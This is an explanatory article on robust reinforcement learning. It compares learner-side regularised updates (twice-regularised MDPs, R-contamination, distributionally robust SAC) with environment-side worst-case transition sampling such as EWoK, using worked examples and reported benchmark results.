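# Robust reinforcement learning: simulating worst-case transitions during training or regularising the learning update

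## What is a robust policy, and where in training can robustness be added?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Much of this training happens in simulators, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damage. No simulator copies the world exactly, though, so behaviour that works very well in simulation can work badly in the real world. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train behaviour that still works when the environment responds to actions somewhat differently than the training simulator did. Engineers can add robustness in the learning algorithm, by making its updates more pessimistic about what happens next, or in the simulator, by making unlucky outcomes more frequent during training.

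### Two environments that are almost the same

*First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes right, it immediately receives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. If it goes left, it walks down a long corridor with no further choices and collects a slightly larger reward, say 1.01, at the end. In the first environment, every step along the corridor succeeds, so going left is better by 0.01.

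The second environment is the same except that each step along the corridor succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise drops the agent into a dead end with no reward. Going right still earns 1, but going left along a corridor of n steps now earns 1.01 × 0.99ⁿ on average. This is just below 1 for one step and about 0.37 for a hundred. With a hundred steps, an agent that tossed a coin at the fork would earn more on average (0.68) than one that followed the best policy from the first environment.

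The damage comes from errors compounding across steps. An error of one percentage point per step is hard to notice in any single step, and the agent gets no feedback on its effect until the end of the corridor. Li and colleagues conjecture that this kind of sparse reward is one reason trained agents are brittle in practice. The example proves that the failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does.

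### The ordinary problem

Researchers model such situations as Markov decision processes. A *state* s describes the agent's situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. In the example, the state is the agent's place in the corridor. An *action* a is one of the agent's options in that state. After each action, the agent receives a numerical *reward* r(s,a) and the environment moves to a next state s'. The *transition kernel* P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s. Only this kernel differs between the two corridors. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

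The agent aims for a high *return*, the sum of all its rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (Li and colleagues enlarge the reward at the end of the corridor to cancel the discounting exactly, so the arithmetic above needs no γ.) The *value function* v(s) is a policy's average return starting from state s. Q(s,a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that.

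The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, and this gives a way to compute it. One starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

The new estimate for a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), show that each sweep over all states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the estimates converge on the true values. To find the best policy, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum.

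A learning algorithm usually does not have access to P. It takes an action, observes one next state s', and moves its estimate of Q(s,a) toward the *target* r + γv(s'). A single target is noisy, but over many visits to the same state and action the targets average out to the bracket in the formula. Standard algorithms such as DQN, PPO, SAC and TD3 all learn from sampled next states. An engineer can add robustness to any such standard, non-robust algorithm, which is then called the *base learner*.

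### The robust problem

The *nominal kernel*, P̄, is the transition kernel of the training simulator before anyone perturbs it. The *uncertainty set* is the set of kernels that the policy should withstand, usually a ball around P̄ whose size is called the *radius*. The uncertainty normally excludes rewards because, as Li and colleagues point out, the user usually chooses the reward and so knows it.

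Defining a ball requires a measure of distance between probability distributions. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A total variation ball has radius σ. The *KL divergence* of P from P̄ is the sum of P(s') ln(P(s')/P̄(s')) over next states s', and a KL ball has radius β.

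In the corridor, the two environments are 0.01 apart in total variation at every step, but their KL divergence with P first and P̄ second is infinite, because the slippery corridor leads to a dead end that the nominal one never reaches from the same states. A KL ball that uses this order therefore contains only kernels that reweight next states the simulator can already produce. In the reverse order, the divergence is about 0.01. Nilim and El Ghaoui consider both orders in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

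With an uncertainty set 𝒫 in hand, the robust problem is to find the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J_P(\pi)$$

Here J_P(π) is the expected return of policy π when transitions follow P. We can think of this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and then an adversary who has seen it picks the kernel in the set that gives the policy the lowest expected return. This kernel is the *worst-case kernel* for that policy, and the policy's expected return from a state under it is the policy's *robust value* at that state.

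The radius determines how cautious the robust policy is. With a hundred corridor steps, a slip probability of about one in ten thousand per step cancels the advantage of going left. Any total-variation radius above that makes the robust policy go right and give up 0.01 in the nominal environment. In simulator training, the engineer usually tunes the radius.

Maximising average return is a different goal from robustness. *Domain randomisation*, a popular technique, trains one policy over many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. It maximises expected return across them, as Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) note in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*. Suppose training mixes the two 100-step corridors. If the slippery one appears in fewer than about one in 64 episodes, going left still has the higher average return, so a policy trained this way would keep going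 left.

### Rectangularity

The idea of a worst case over transition kernels goes back at least to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory comes mainly from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In both, the transition probabilities are estimated from limited data, and the uncertainty set is a confidence region around the estimate. The same mathematics applies when the nominal kernel is a simulator.

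*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The problem becomes tractable if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, which means the adversary may choose the transitions of each state-action pair independently. Iyengar's 2002 report *Robust dynamic programming* describes this as a form of independence, in which the adversary's choice for one pair does not limit its later choices.

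In an example from Grand-Clément without rectangularity, a single unknown number p governs the transitions out of two states. The adversary's best choice is p = 1 at one state and p = 0 at the other, but it must use the same value at both. The worst kernel therefore depends on where the agent starts and cannot be found one state at a time. Under rectangularity this conflict disappears. The adversary's task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, whose actions are the transition probabilities it may choose at each state, and the usual methods solve it.

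This gives the *robust Bellman update*, which is the ordinary one with the expected next-state value replaced by its minimum over the uncertainty set:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P_{sa} \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\, v(s') \Big]$$

The set 𝒫ₛₐ contains the next-state distributions that the adversary may use after action a in state s. This update also shrinks errors by a factor of γ per sweep, and it converges to the robust value. In the corridor, the ordinary update sets the value of each position to γ times the value of the next. If the uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius 0.01, the adversary shifts 0.01 of the probability to the dead end, whose value is 0. The robust update then gives 0.99γ times the value of the next position. Over a hundred steps, the factors of 0.99 multiply to the 0.37 computed earlier.

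The drawback of rectangularity is that real uncertainty is often not rectangular. If a simulated robot has the wrong mass, it has the wrong mass in every state at once. A rectangular set wide enough to cover all the plausible masses also contains kernels in which the robot's mass changes from state to state, always taking the value that hurts performance most. The robust policy is optimised against these kernels even though no such robot exists. Zouitine and colleagues call such policies very conservative by design, especially when the set is large.

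Under a looser version, s-rectangularity, the adversary's choices are independent across states, but the transitions it chooses for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. The best policy may then have to randomise. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example where the best policy picks one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Iyengar shows that a deterministic policy is enough when the adversary's choices are independent for every state-action pair.

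Robust formulations differ in whether the adversary may change the kernel during an episode. A simulator with the wrong friction is usually wrong in the same way throughout, which suggests a fixed kernel, while the robust Bellman update allows a new choice at every step. Zouitine and colleagues recall that the two versions have the same solution for rectangular sets and policies that use only the current state. A policy with memory, however, may be able to work out which kernel it faces. Grand-Clément gives a case with two possible kernels where the first transition reveals which one holds, and a policy that remembers that transition beats every policy that does not. Instead of adapting in this way, standard robust training looks for one fixed rule that works for every kernel in the set.

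### Two places in the training loop

One round of training, in simplified form, goes like this:

1. The learner, in state s, picks an action a from its current policy.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s'.
3. The learner computes the target r + γv(s').
4. The learner moves its value estimates toward the target and adjusts its policy.

The minimum from the robust Bellman update can enter at step 3 or at step 2.

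A *learner-side method* changes step 3. The environment still returns next states from the nominal kernel, but the learner replaces γv(s') in its target with an estimate of γ times the worst-case average. The learner can't compute this minimum directly because it ranges over distributions that the learner never samples from, so it needs a formula that expresses the worst case through quantities it can estimate from nominal data. The result often looks like the ordinary target minus a penalty. In the corridor, the penalty is 0.01γ times the difference in value between the next position and the dead end. Adding such a penalty is called regularising the update.

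An *environment-side method* changes step 2 and leaves the learner unchanged. It relies on a result by Li and colleagues that, for rectangular sets, the robust value of a policy equals its ordinary value under its worst-case kernel. If the environment draws s' from that kernel, the unmodified target r + γv(s') therefore has the right average. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach with an algorithm called EWoK, which approximates the worst-case kernel by resampling next states from the simulator.

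The worst-case kernel is hard to find because it depends on the policy. For an agent that always goes right at the fork, every kernel in the set is equally bad, and the slippery corridor becomes the worst case only once the agent starts going left. The worst-case kernel also depends on the robust values of the next states, which the learner is still estimating. It therefore changes during training, and an environment-side method has to track it.

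*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, uses the same division for methods that learn by interacting with an environment, sorting them into learner-centric and environment-centric. Some of its learner-centric methods train against corrupted observations, where the agent misperceives the state but the environment behaves normally. This is a separate problem from a changed transition kernel.

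## How does changing the learning update make a policy robust?

A learner-side method has to find the minimum in the robust Bellman update using only nominal transitions. Solving for it directly means solving a small optimisation problem over next-state distributions for every state and action in every sweep, which is slow even in tiny environments. For several common uncertainty sets, the minimum can be shown algebraically to equal the ordinary average minus a penalty, so the learner only has to subtract that penalty.

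### From a minimum to a penalty

Uncertain rewards are the easiest case. Suppose the learner knows the transitions exactly, but each action's true reward in state s differs from r(s,a) by some error e(a). The adversary picks the errors, and the list of them may have length at most α_r. Length here means the square root of the sum of squares, written ‖·‖. Under policy π, the errors change the expected reward by the sum of π(a|s)e(a) over actions. This sum is lowest when the list of errors points in exactly the opposite direction to the list of action probabilities, and it then equals −α_r‖π(·|s)‖. A minimum over infinitely many reward functions has become one subtraction:

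$$v(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \Big] - \alpha_r \,\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|$$

This penalty depends only on the policy. With two actions, ‖π(·|s)‖ is 1 for an agent that always picks the same action and about 0.71 for one that picks each with equal probability. An adversary with a limited budget does the most harm to an agent that relies on a single action, so the penalty pushes the agent to spread probability across actions.

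Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved the general version in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. They start from the fact that a policy's robust value is the largest function v that never exceeds its own Bellman update under any model in the uncertainty set. This condition holds for every model exactly when it holds for the worst one, so they consider only the worst model and work out its contribution in closed form. The result is the condition for an ordinary value function with a penalty subtracted. For a ball of reward errors, the penalty is the one above. Other reward sets give different penalties, which are also functions of the policy.

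Practitioners had been adding regularisation terms for years for reasons other than robustness. SAC (soft actor-critic) gives the policy a bonus for its entropy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which measures how random it is. The bonus encourages exploration and steadies training. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, identifies the set of possible rewards for which this bonus gives the worst case. In that set, each action's true reward exceeds the nominal one by at least ln(1/π(a|s)). The worst case therefore adds exactly that amount, and its average over the policy's actions is the entropy.

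This protection is odd because the set contains no reward below the nominal one. A closely related regulariser, the KL divergence of the policy from a uniform one, shifts every reward in the set by the same constant and is easier to interpret. With two actions, if the agent picks the first 90% of the time, the worst-case reward is 0.59 below nominal for the first action and 1.61 above nominal for the second, so the adversary lowers the reward of the action the agent favours. In both versions the set depends on the policy, whereas in an ordinary robust problem the set is fixed in advance.

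Entropy regularisation covers uncertain rewards but not uncertain transitions. Eysenbach and Levine link maximum-entropy policies to a form of transition robustness, but Derman and colleagues describe the link as weak and limited to specific uncertainty sets.

### Uncertain transitions

For transitions, write the true kernel in state s as P̄ + U, where U(s',a) is the error in the probability of reaching s' after action a. The table U may have length at most α_P. The errors change the expected next-state value by the sum of π(a|s)U(s',a)v(s') over all actions and next states. The argument from the reward case applies again, with the table of products π(a|s)v(s') in place of the list of action probabilities. The length of that table is the length of v times the length of π(·|s), so the worst case costs γα_P‖v‖‖π(·|s)‖. With both kinds of uncertainty, the update becomes

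$$v(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \Big] - \|\pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\big(\alpha_r + \gamma\,\alpha_P \|v\|\big)$$

Derman and colleagues call this the *twice regularised* update, or R², because it penalises both the policy and the value function. It works for any norm, as long as the penalty uses the matching dual norm.

This case is harder than the reward case because the penalty depends on v. The learner has to recompute the penalty as its estimates change, and the update is guaranteed to converge only if the radius is small enough. When the adversary chooses independently for each state-action pair, the policy norm drops out and the penalty for each pair is α_r + γα_P‖v‖.

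Derman and colleagues measured the time saved on a 5×5 grid, where the agent starts in a random cell and an episode ends when it reaches a reward of 1 or 10. For a policy that moves at random, the penalty and a numerical solver gave the same robust values, as the theory predicts. They then searched for the best policy with modified policy iteration, a planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

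| Seconds to converge on the 5×5 grid | Ordinary update | Regularised update | Robust update with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a fixed policy | 0.008 | 0.02 | 54.8 |
| Find the best policy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 118.6 |

The regularised evaluation took 2.5 times as long as the ordinary one, and the solver took 2,740 times as long as the regularised one. The solver is a slow baseline, though. Derman and colleagues cite much faster algorithms that exploit the structure of particular norms, but the grid experiment does not include them.

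The same penalty works in Q-learning, which estimates Q(s,a) from sampled transitions. On a 10×10 grid, one update took about 1 microsecond for ordinary Q-learning, 8 for the regularised version and 30,000 for the version that solves the minimisation with a solver. With neural networks, on three classic control tasks (Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountaincar), a learning step took about 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary version, 0.8 for the regularised one and 7.7 for the solver-based one. Derman and colleagues then changed physical parameters such as gravity. The regularised agents did about as well as the solver-based ones, and both usually did better than the ordinary agents. There was no clear difference between the three when the mass of the pole in Cartpole changed.

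### What the worst-case kernel looks like

Nothing in the derivation above forces P̄ + U to be a probability distribution. All the errors could be negative, so that the next-state probabilities sum to less than one. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, require the errors for each state-action pair to sum to zero. The adversary can then only move probability from some states to others. If every state is worth 100, moving probability around changes nothing and the penalty should be zero, yet ‖v‖ is large. The corrected penalty replaces ‖v‖ with the spread of the values:

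$$\text{penalty} = \gamma\,\alpha_P\,\mathrm{spread}(v), \qquad \mathrm{spread}(v) = \min_{w}\, \|v - w\|_q$$

Here w is a single number subtracted from every state's value, and q is the dual exponent of the p-norm that defines the ball (1/p + 1/q = 1). For a ball measured by the sum of absolute errors (p = 1), the spread is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. For a Euclidean ball (p = 2), it is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. Total variation is half the sum of absolute errors, so a total-variation radius σ gives a penalty of γσ(max v − min v).

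The correction adds little computing time. With 100 states and 20 actions, Kumar and colleagues found that repeated robust updates for the absolute-error ball took 1.4 times as long as ordinary ones, while a linear-programming solver took about 16,700 times as long. Norms without a closed form need a binary search for the spread, which made updates take three to six times as long as ordinary ones.

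They also worked out the best policy when the adversary's choices are independent across states but not across actions. This policy never takes actions whose value falls below a threshold and randomises among the rest. Suppose three actions have values 1.01, 1 and 0.9, the ball is Euclidean and the penalty is 0.1 times ‖π(·|s)‖. The best policy takes the first action 54% of the time, the second 46% and the third never. An entropy-regularised policy would give the third action some probability.

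Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, went on to find the worst-case kernel itself. When the adversary chooses independently for each state-action pair, it is

$$P_{\text{worst}}(s'|s,a) = \bar P(s'|s,a) - \alpha_P(s,a)\, u(s')$$

The vector u is positive for states with high robust value, negative for states with low robust value, and sums to zero. For a Euclidean ball, u is the value function minus its mean, rescaled to length 1. For example, if three states have robust values 10, 6 and 2 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average next-state value is 7.2. Then u is (0.71, 0, −0.71), and a radius of 0.05 moves 0.035 of the probability from the best state to the worst. The average falls by 0.28 to 6.92, and this drop equals the radius times the spread.

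Only the radius in this formula depends on the current state and action, so the change to the kernel is a rank-one matrix: a column of radii multiplied by the single row u.

If the radius is the same everywhere, the penalty is a fixed number. In a task that never ends, subtracting it from every reward lowers the values but leaves the policy the same as in ordinary learning. Derman and colleagues used equal radii in the grid and control experiments above, where episodes do end. There the penalty can change the policy, but only by giving the agent a reason to make episodes shorter or longer.

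The corridor from the first section shows the problem. Suppose the agent stays in a worthless final state forever after going right or slipping. A real adversary could not make it do any worse there. The formula still applies the penalty, because it subtracts probability from valuable states that the agent had no chance of reaching, which makes those probabilities negative. The penalty is then the same on both branches of the fork, and the agent still goes left.

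The theory avoids this by assuming a radius small enough to keep every probability valid, but there may be no such positive radius if some transitions have probability zero. Kumar and colleagues say that practical methods generally ignore the constraint, and they accept that the set may then include absurd models.

A better fix is to tell the learner which next states are possible. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by excluding "forbidden" transitions, so the spread covers only the remaining states. If the engineer lists the next position and the dead end as the possible next states in the corridor, the formula gives the correct robust penalty from the first section, and with a hundred steps the agent goes right. But the learner never sees the dead end in nominal data, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

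### The robust policy gradient

Many algorithms, including PPO, directly adjust the policy in the direction that raises the return, called the *policy gradient*. In the ordinary case, it is the sum over states and actions of d(s)Q(s,a)∇π(a|s), where d(s) counts the agent's visits to state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(a|s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely in state s.

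If only the rewards are uncertain, the visits stay the same and the learner needs only a penalised Q. If the transitions are uncertain, the robust gradient needs the visits under the worst-case kernel as well as the robust Q. The nominal simulator does not produce those visits. Because the worst-case kernel is a rank-one change to the nominal one, Kumar and colleagues could express its visits through nominal quantities:

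$$\nabla J_{\text{robust}} = \sum_{s,a} \big(\bar d(s) - c(s)\big)\, Q_{\text{robust}}(s,a)\, \nabla \pi(a|s), \qquad c(s) = \frac{\gamma\,\langle \bar d, \alpha^\pi\rangle}{1 + \gamma\,\langle d_u, \alpha^\pi\rangle}\; d_u(s)$$

Here d̄ is the nominal visit count, α^π(s) is the average radius in state s under the policy, ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product, and d_u is the visit count that would result if episodes started from the vector u instead of the usual starting states. The correction c(s) moves weight from the states the agent visits in the nominal simulator to the low-value states where the worst-case kernel would send it.

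When the nominal kernel is known, all of this takes little computation. On random problems with 500 states and 50 actions, a robust gradient took 1.3 times as long as an ordinary one. A method based on linear programming took 925 times as long, or 5,343 times when the adversary's choices for different actions were linked.

The correction is harder to estimate for a learner that only has samples. The vector u contains negative numbers, so it isn't a distribution from which a simulator could start episodes, and Kumar and colleagues say it is unclear how to estimate the correction without bias. Reweighting ordinary samples is possible but adds variance. A learner can leave the correction out and combine a robust Q with nominal visits, but it then follows a different gradient, which gives too little weight to the states that matter most in the worst case. The derivation also relies on norm balls,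 and it is still unclear whether it extends to KL balls.

### R-contamination

One uncertainty set makes the learner's job almost trivial. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, took the *R-contamination* model from robust statistics. With probability 1 − R the environment follows the nominal kernel, and with probability R the adversary chooses the next state freely. The adversary's best choice is always the state with the lowest value, so the learner's target becomes

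$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-R)\, v(s') + R\, \min_{x} v(x)\Big]$$

where x ranges over all states. (Wang and Zou minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so their formula has a maximum.) The nominal kernel enters only through an ordinary average, so a single observed next state s' gives an unbiased estimate. The learner stores the same table as in ordinary Q-learning and does not need a model of the transitions. The set is still in use: *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same set and the same Q-learning update.

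This makes the policy conservative, because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state anywhere, whether or not the agent could get there. A robot crossing a flat floor has to plan as if, at every step, it could land at the bottom of a distant staircase with probability R. For the three states from before, with R = 0.1, the worst-case average is 6.68 if the lowest value in the whole environment is 2. If a state worth −100 exists somewhere else, the average drops to −3.52, even though the simulator never goes there from the current state.

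Wang and Zou show that their R-contamination set lies inside the total-variation ball of radius R. An adversary can therefore do at least as much harm with the ball, which makes the ball at least as conservative, although Wang and Zou remark that it is less so. In the three-state example, a total-variation radius of 0.1 gives 6.4, which is lower than the 6.68 for R-contamination. Both sets are conservative because they ignore whether a state is reachable.

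The term γR min v is the same for every state and action, so in a task that never ends it has no effect on decisions. The robust policy is therefore the one an ordinary learner would find with a discount factor of γ(1 − R) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891, and the agent effectively looks about nine steps ahead instead of a hundred. This is sensible in the corridor, where the danger grows with the number of steps, but less useful when the risky route is the short one.

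### KL balls and distributionally robust SAC

A KL ball with the nominal kernel in second place leaves unreachable states out, as the first section explained. The minimum over such a ball has no simple penalty formula, but it reduces to a maximisation over one number λ:

$$\min_{P:\, \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar P)\,\le\,\beta}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s') \;=\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{ -\lambda \ln \sum_{s'} \bar P(s')\, e^{-v(s')/\lambda} \;-\; \lambda\beta \Big\}$$

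The only transition kernel on the right-hand side is the nominal one. The exponential gives extra weight to low-value next states, and a smaller λ increases that extra weight. The last term penalises a large λ, so the best λ depends on the radius β. In the three-state example with β = 0.1, the best λ is about 7.3. The corresponding worst-case kernel has probabilities of about 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37, and the average next-state value falls from 7.2 to 5.76.

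Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built this formula into SAC. Their method, distributionally robust SAC (*DR-SAC*), learns offline from a fixed dataset of transitions. It uses the formula in the targets for Q and otherwise trains the policy much as SAC does. They had to solve two practical problems.

The best λ differs for every state and action, and solving for each one separately takes a lot of computation. Cui and colleagues instead train one neural network, g(s,a), to output λ for any pair, choosing its parameters to maximise the average of the right-hand side over the dataset. This works because the average of the separate maxima equals the maximum of the average over functions of state and action. A network can only approximate the best function, so some error remains. In their experiments, the network needed five gradient steps per update. The full method took less than 2% of the training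 time of a version that solved for each λ separately, and its policies were at least as robust.

The other problem is that the formula takes the logarithm of an average, which a single observed next state isn't enough to estimate. With one sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave v(s') − λβ. The best λ is then 0, which gives the ordinary, non-robust target. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data resembling its training examples, to produce several plausible next states for each state and action.

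They trained on five standard control tasks and then changed the physics or added noise. The largest gain was in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. With the engines 30% weaker than in training, distributionally robust SAC's reward was 9.8 times SAC's. With a 20% change it averaged 240, and every other method fell below 180. In Pendulum it beat SAC by 35% when the pendulum's length changed by 20%. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it stayed above 6,300 for all changes of up to 50% in one joint's damping, while SAC fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%. The factor of 9.8 is therefore not typical, and such ratios grow quickly when the baseline's reward is close to zero.

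The other robust method in the comparison, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), is an earlier offline algorithm that uses total variation. It took much longer to train, mostly because it needs about 1,000 gradient steps per update to solve its inner problem.

| Training time in minutes | Cartpole | LunarLander | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Distributionally robust SAC | 4 | 36 | 32 |
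| Fitted Q-iteration (not robust) | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| RFQI | 93 | 238 | 159 |

The reward comparison with RFQI is less informative because RFQI did badly in Pendulum and HalfCheetah even with unchanged physics. Cui and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the algorithm and how they collected the data.

The source of the robustness is also unclear in some of these tasks. The standard versions of Pendulum and HalfCheetah are deterministic, so each state and action leads to only one next state, and a KL ball around such a transition kernel contains only that kernel. Unless the data contain noise, the adversary can only exploit the spread in the autoencoder's samples. The method may then protect against the autoencoder's errors more than against any specified change in the physics.

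### Taking the minimum over learned models

A learner can also compare a handful of models directly instead of using either formula. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) do this for offline learning in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*. They train several neural networks on the same dataset to predict the next state and use them as the uncertainty set. For each target, the learner uses the prediction that gives the lowest value. Where the dataset has plenty of data, the predictions are similar and the target is close to the ordinary one. Where it has little, the predictions differ, and taking the minimum lowers the value of actions that lead there.

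This method's robustness comes from the minimum over models. Its regularisation, a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy, serves a different purpose from the penalties above: it makes each step more stable and easier to solve. Lin and colleagues prove that the worst-case return never falls from one policy to the next when the learner solves each step exactly.

On 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, the method averaged 89.1, compared with 88.2 for the next best method. Replacing the worst model with a randomly chosen one lowered the score on every dataset, by between 1% and 72%, so taking the minimum over models contributes to the result. But D4RL tests policies in the same simulator that produced the data, so these scores measure protection against errors in the learned models, not against a change in the environment.

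## How can a simulator be made to produce approximately worst-case transitions?

An environment-side method needs a way to draw next states from the worst-case kernel using a simulator that only produces nominal ones.

Simulating worst-case transitions is rarely practical for the norm balls of the previous section. Their worst-case kernel subtracts a multiple of the vector u, which is nonzero in almost every state. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Kernel Approximation*, the first version of the EWoK paper, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023) point out that this would require knowing the value of every state, including states that the simulator never reaches from the current one. The simulator would also have to move the agent directly to those states, which they compare to teleporting. They use a KL ball instead, because its worst-case kernel only changes the probabilities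 of next states that the simulator already produces.

### Deriving the worst-case kernel

The worst-case kernel minimises a policy's return over whole episodes, but for a rectangular set the search reduces to a single step. Wang and colleagues show that if a kernel minimises the average robust value of the next state for each state-action pair, it also minimises the return. So we can look at one pair at a time. Let P̄(s') be the nominal probability of next state s' and v(s') its robust value. The adversary picks new probabilities p(s') to solve

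$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s'} p(s') \ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar P(s')} \le \beta, \qquad \sum_{s'} p(s') = 1$$

The usual way to solve a problem like this is to write down its Lagrangian. This adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by a number that acts as the price of violating it. With κ as the price for the KL constraint and μ as the price for the other, the Lagrangian is

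$$L = \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') + \kappa\Big(\sum_{s'} p(s') \ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar P(s')} - \beta\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_{s'} p(s') - 1\Big)$$

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one p(s') leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to p(s') is zero:

$$v(s') + \kappa\Big(\ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar P(s')} + 1\Big) + \mu = 0$$

Solving for p(s') and writing ω for −(κ + μ) gives

$$P_{\text{worst}}(s'|s,a) = \bar P(s'|s,a)\; e^{-(v(s') - \omega)/\kappa}$$

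The derivation needs no constraint to keep the probabilities non-negative, because an exponential is always positive. The solution is a global minimum because the objective is linear in p and the KL constraint is convex.

This result is Theorem 3.2 of the EWoK paper, which Wang and colleagues posted in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Next states with values below the threshold ω become more likely, and those with values above it become less likely. Because the probabilities must sum to one, ω = −κ ln Σ P̄(s')e^(−v(s')/κ). Wang and colleagues show that ω always lies between the worst-case average and the nominal average of the next-state values.

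The *temperature* κ sets how strongly the kernel favours low-value states, and a smaller κ favours them more strongly. In the theorem, the engineer does not choose κ. The radius β determines it, because the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the nominal ones must be exactly β.

### A worked example

Suppose an action can lead to three next states worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let κ = 5. Multiplying each probability by e^(−v/κ), where v is the state's value, gives weights of 0.095, 0.060 and 0.100. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.255, gives the worst-case probabilities.

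| Value of next state | Nominal probability | Multiplied by | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.372 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.236 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.92 | 0.392 |

The worst next state goes from the least likely to the most likely, and the average next-state value falls from 8.2 to 5.13. The KL divergence from the nominal probabilities is 0.340, so κ = 5 is the right temperature for a radius of 0.340. States worth less than the threshold ω = 6.83 gain probability, including the state worth 6, although it is far from the worst.

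A radius of 0.1 would need a higher temperature, about 8.5. As κ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the worst state. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, note that the KL divergence is then the logarithm of one over that state's nominal probability, which is ln 10, or 2.30, in this example. Increasing the radius beyond that has no effect, because the minimum over the ball is already the lowest value among the possible next states. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) give this limiting case in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*.

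### The algorithm

EWoK approximates this kernel by next-state resampling: it draws several next states from the simulator and keeps one. The engineer chooses the number of draws N and the temperature κ. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent picks an action a from its current policy.
2. The simulator runs action a from state s N times, which gives N next states s¹, …, sᴺ from the nominal kernel.
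3. EWoK looks up the learner's current value estimate for each of them and keeps one. It keeps sⁱ with probability proportional to exp(−(v(sⁱ) − v̄)/κ), where v̄ is the mean of the N values.
4. The kept state becomes the agent's next state, and the transition goes into the learner's data buffer.
5. An ordinary, non-robust learner updates the policy and the value function from the buffer.

Step 3 uses v̄ where the theorem has ω. Wang and colleagues call this an approximation and mention quantiles as an alternative, but the choice doesn't affect the sampling. Changing this number multiplies all N weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. In the example, using the mean of 8.2 instead of 6.83 makes every weight 1.31 times as large and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the mean is still useful in code because it keeps the exponentials from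 becoming too large or too small for the computer to handle.

Step 4 matters as much as step 3 because the episode continues from the kept state. With EWoK, the agent visits states as it would under worst-case transitions, so the learner doesn't have to estimate the visits required for the robust policy gradient from nominal data. If the agent drifts toward a dangerous region, the next draw starts there, and the learner gets plenty of practice in recovering.

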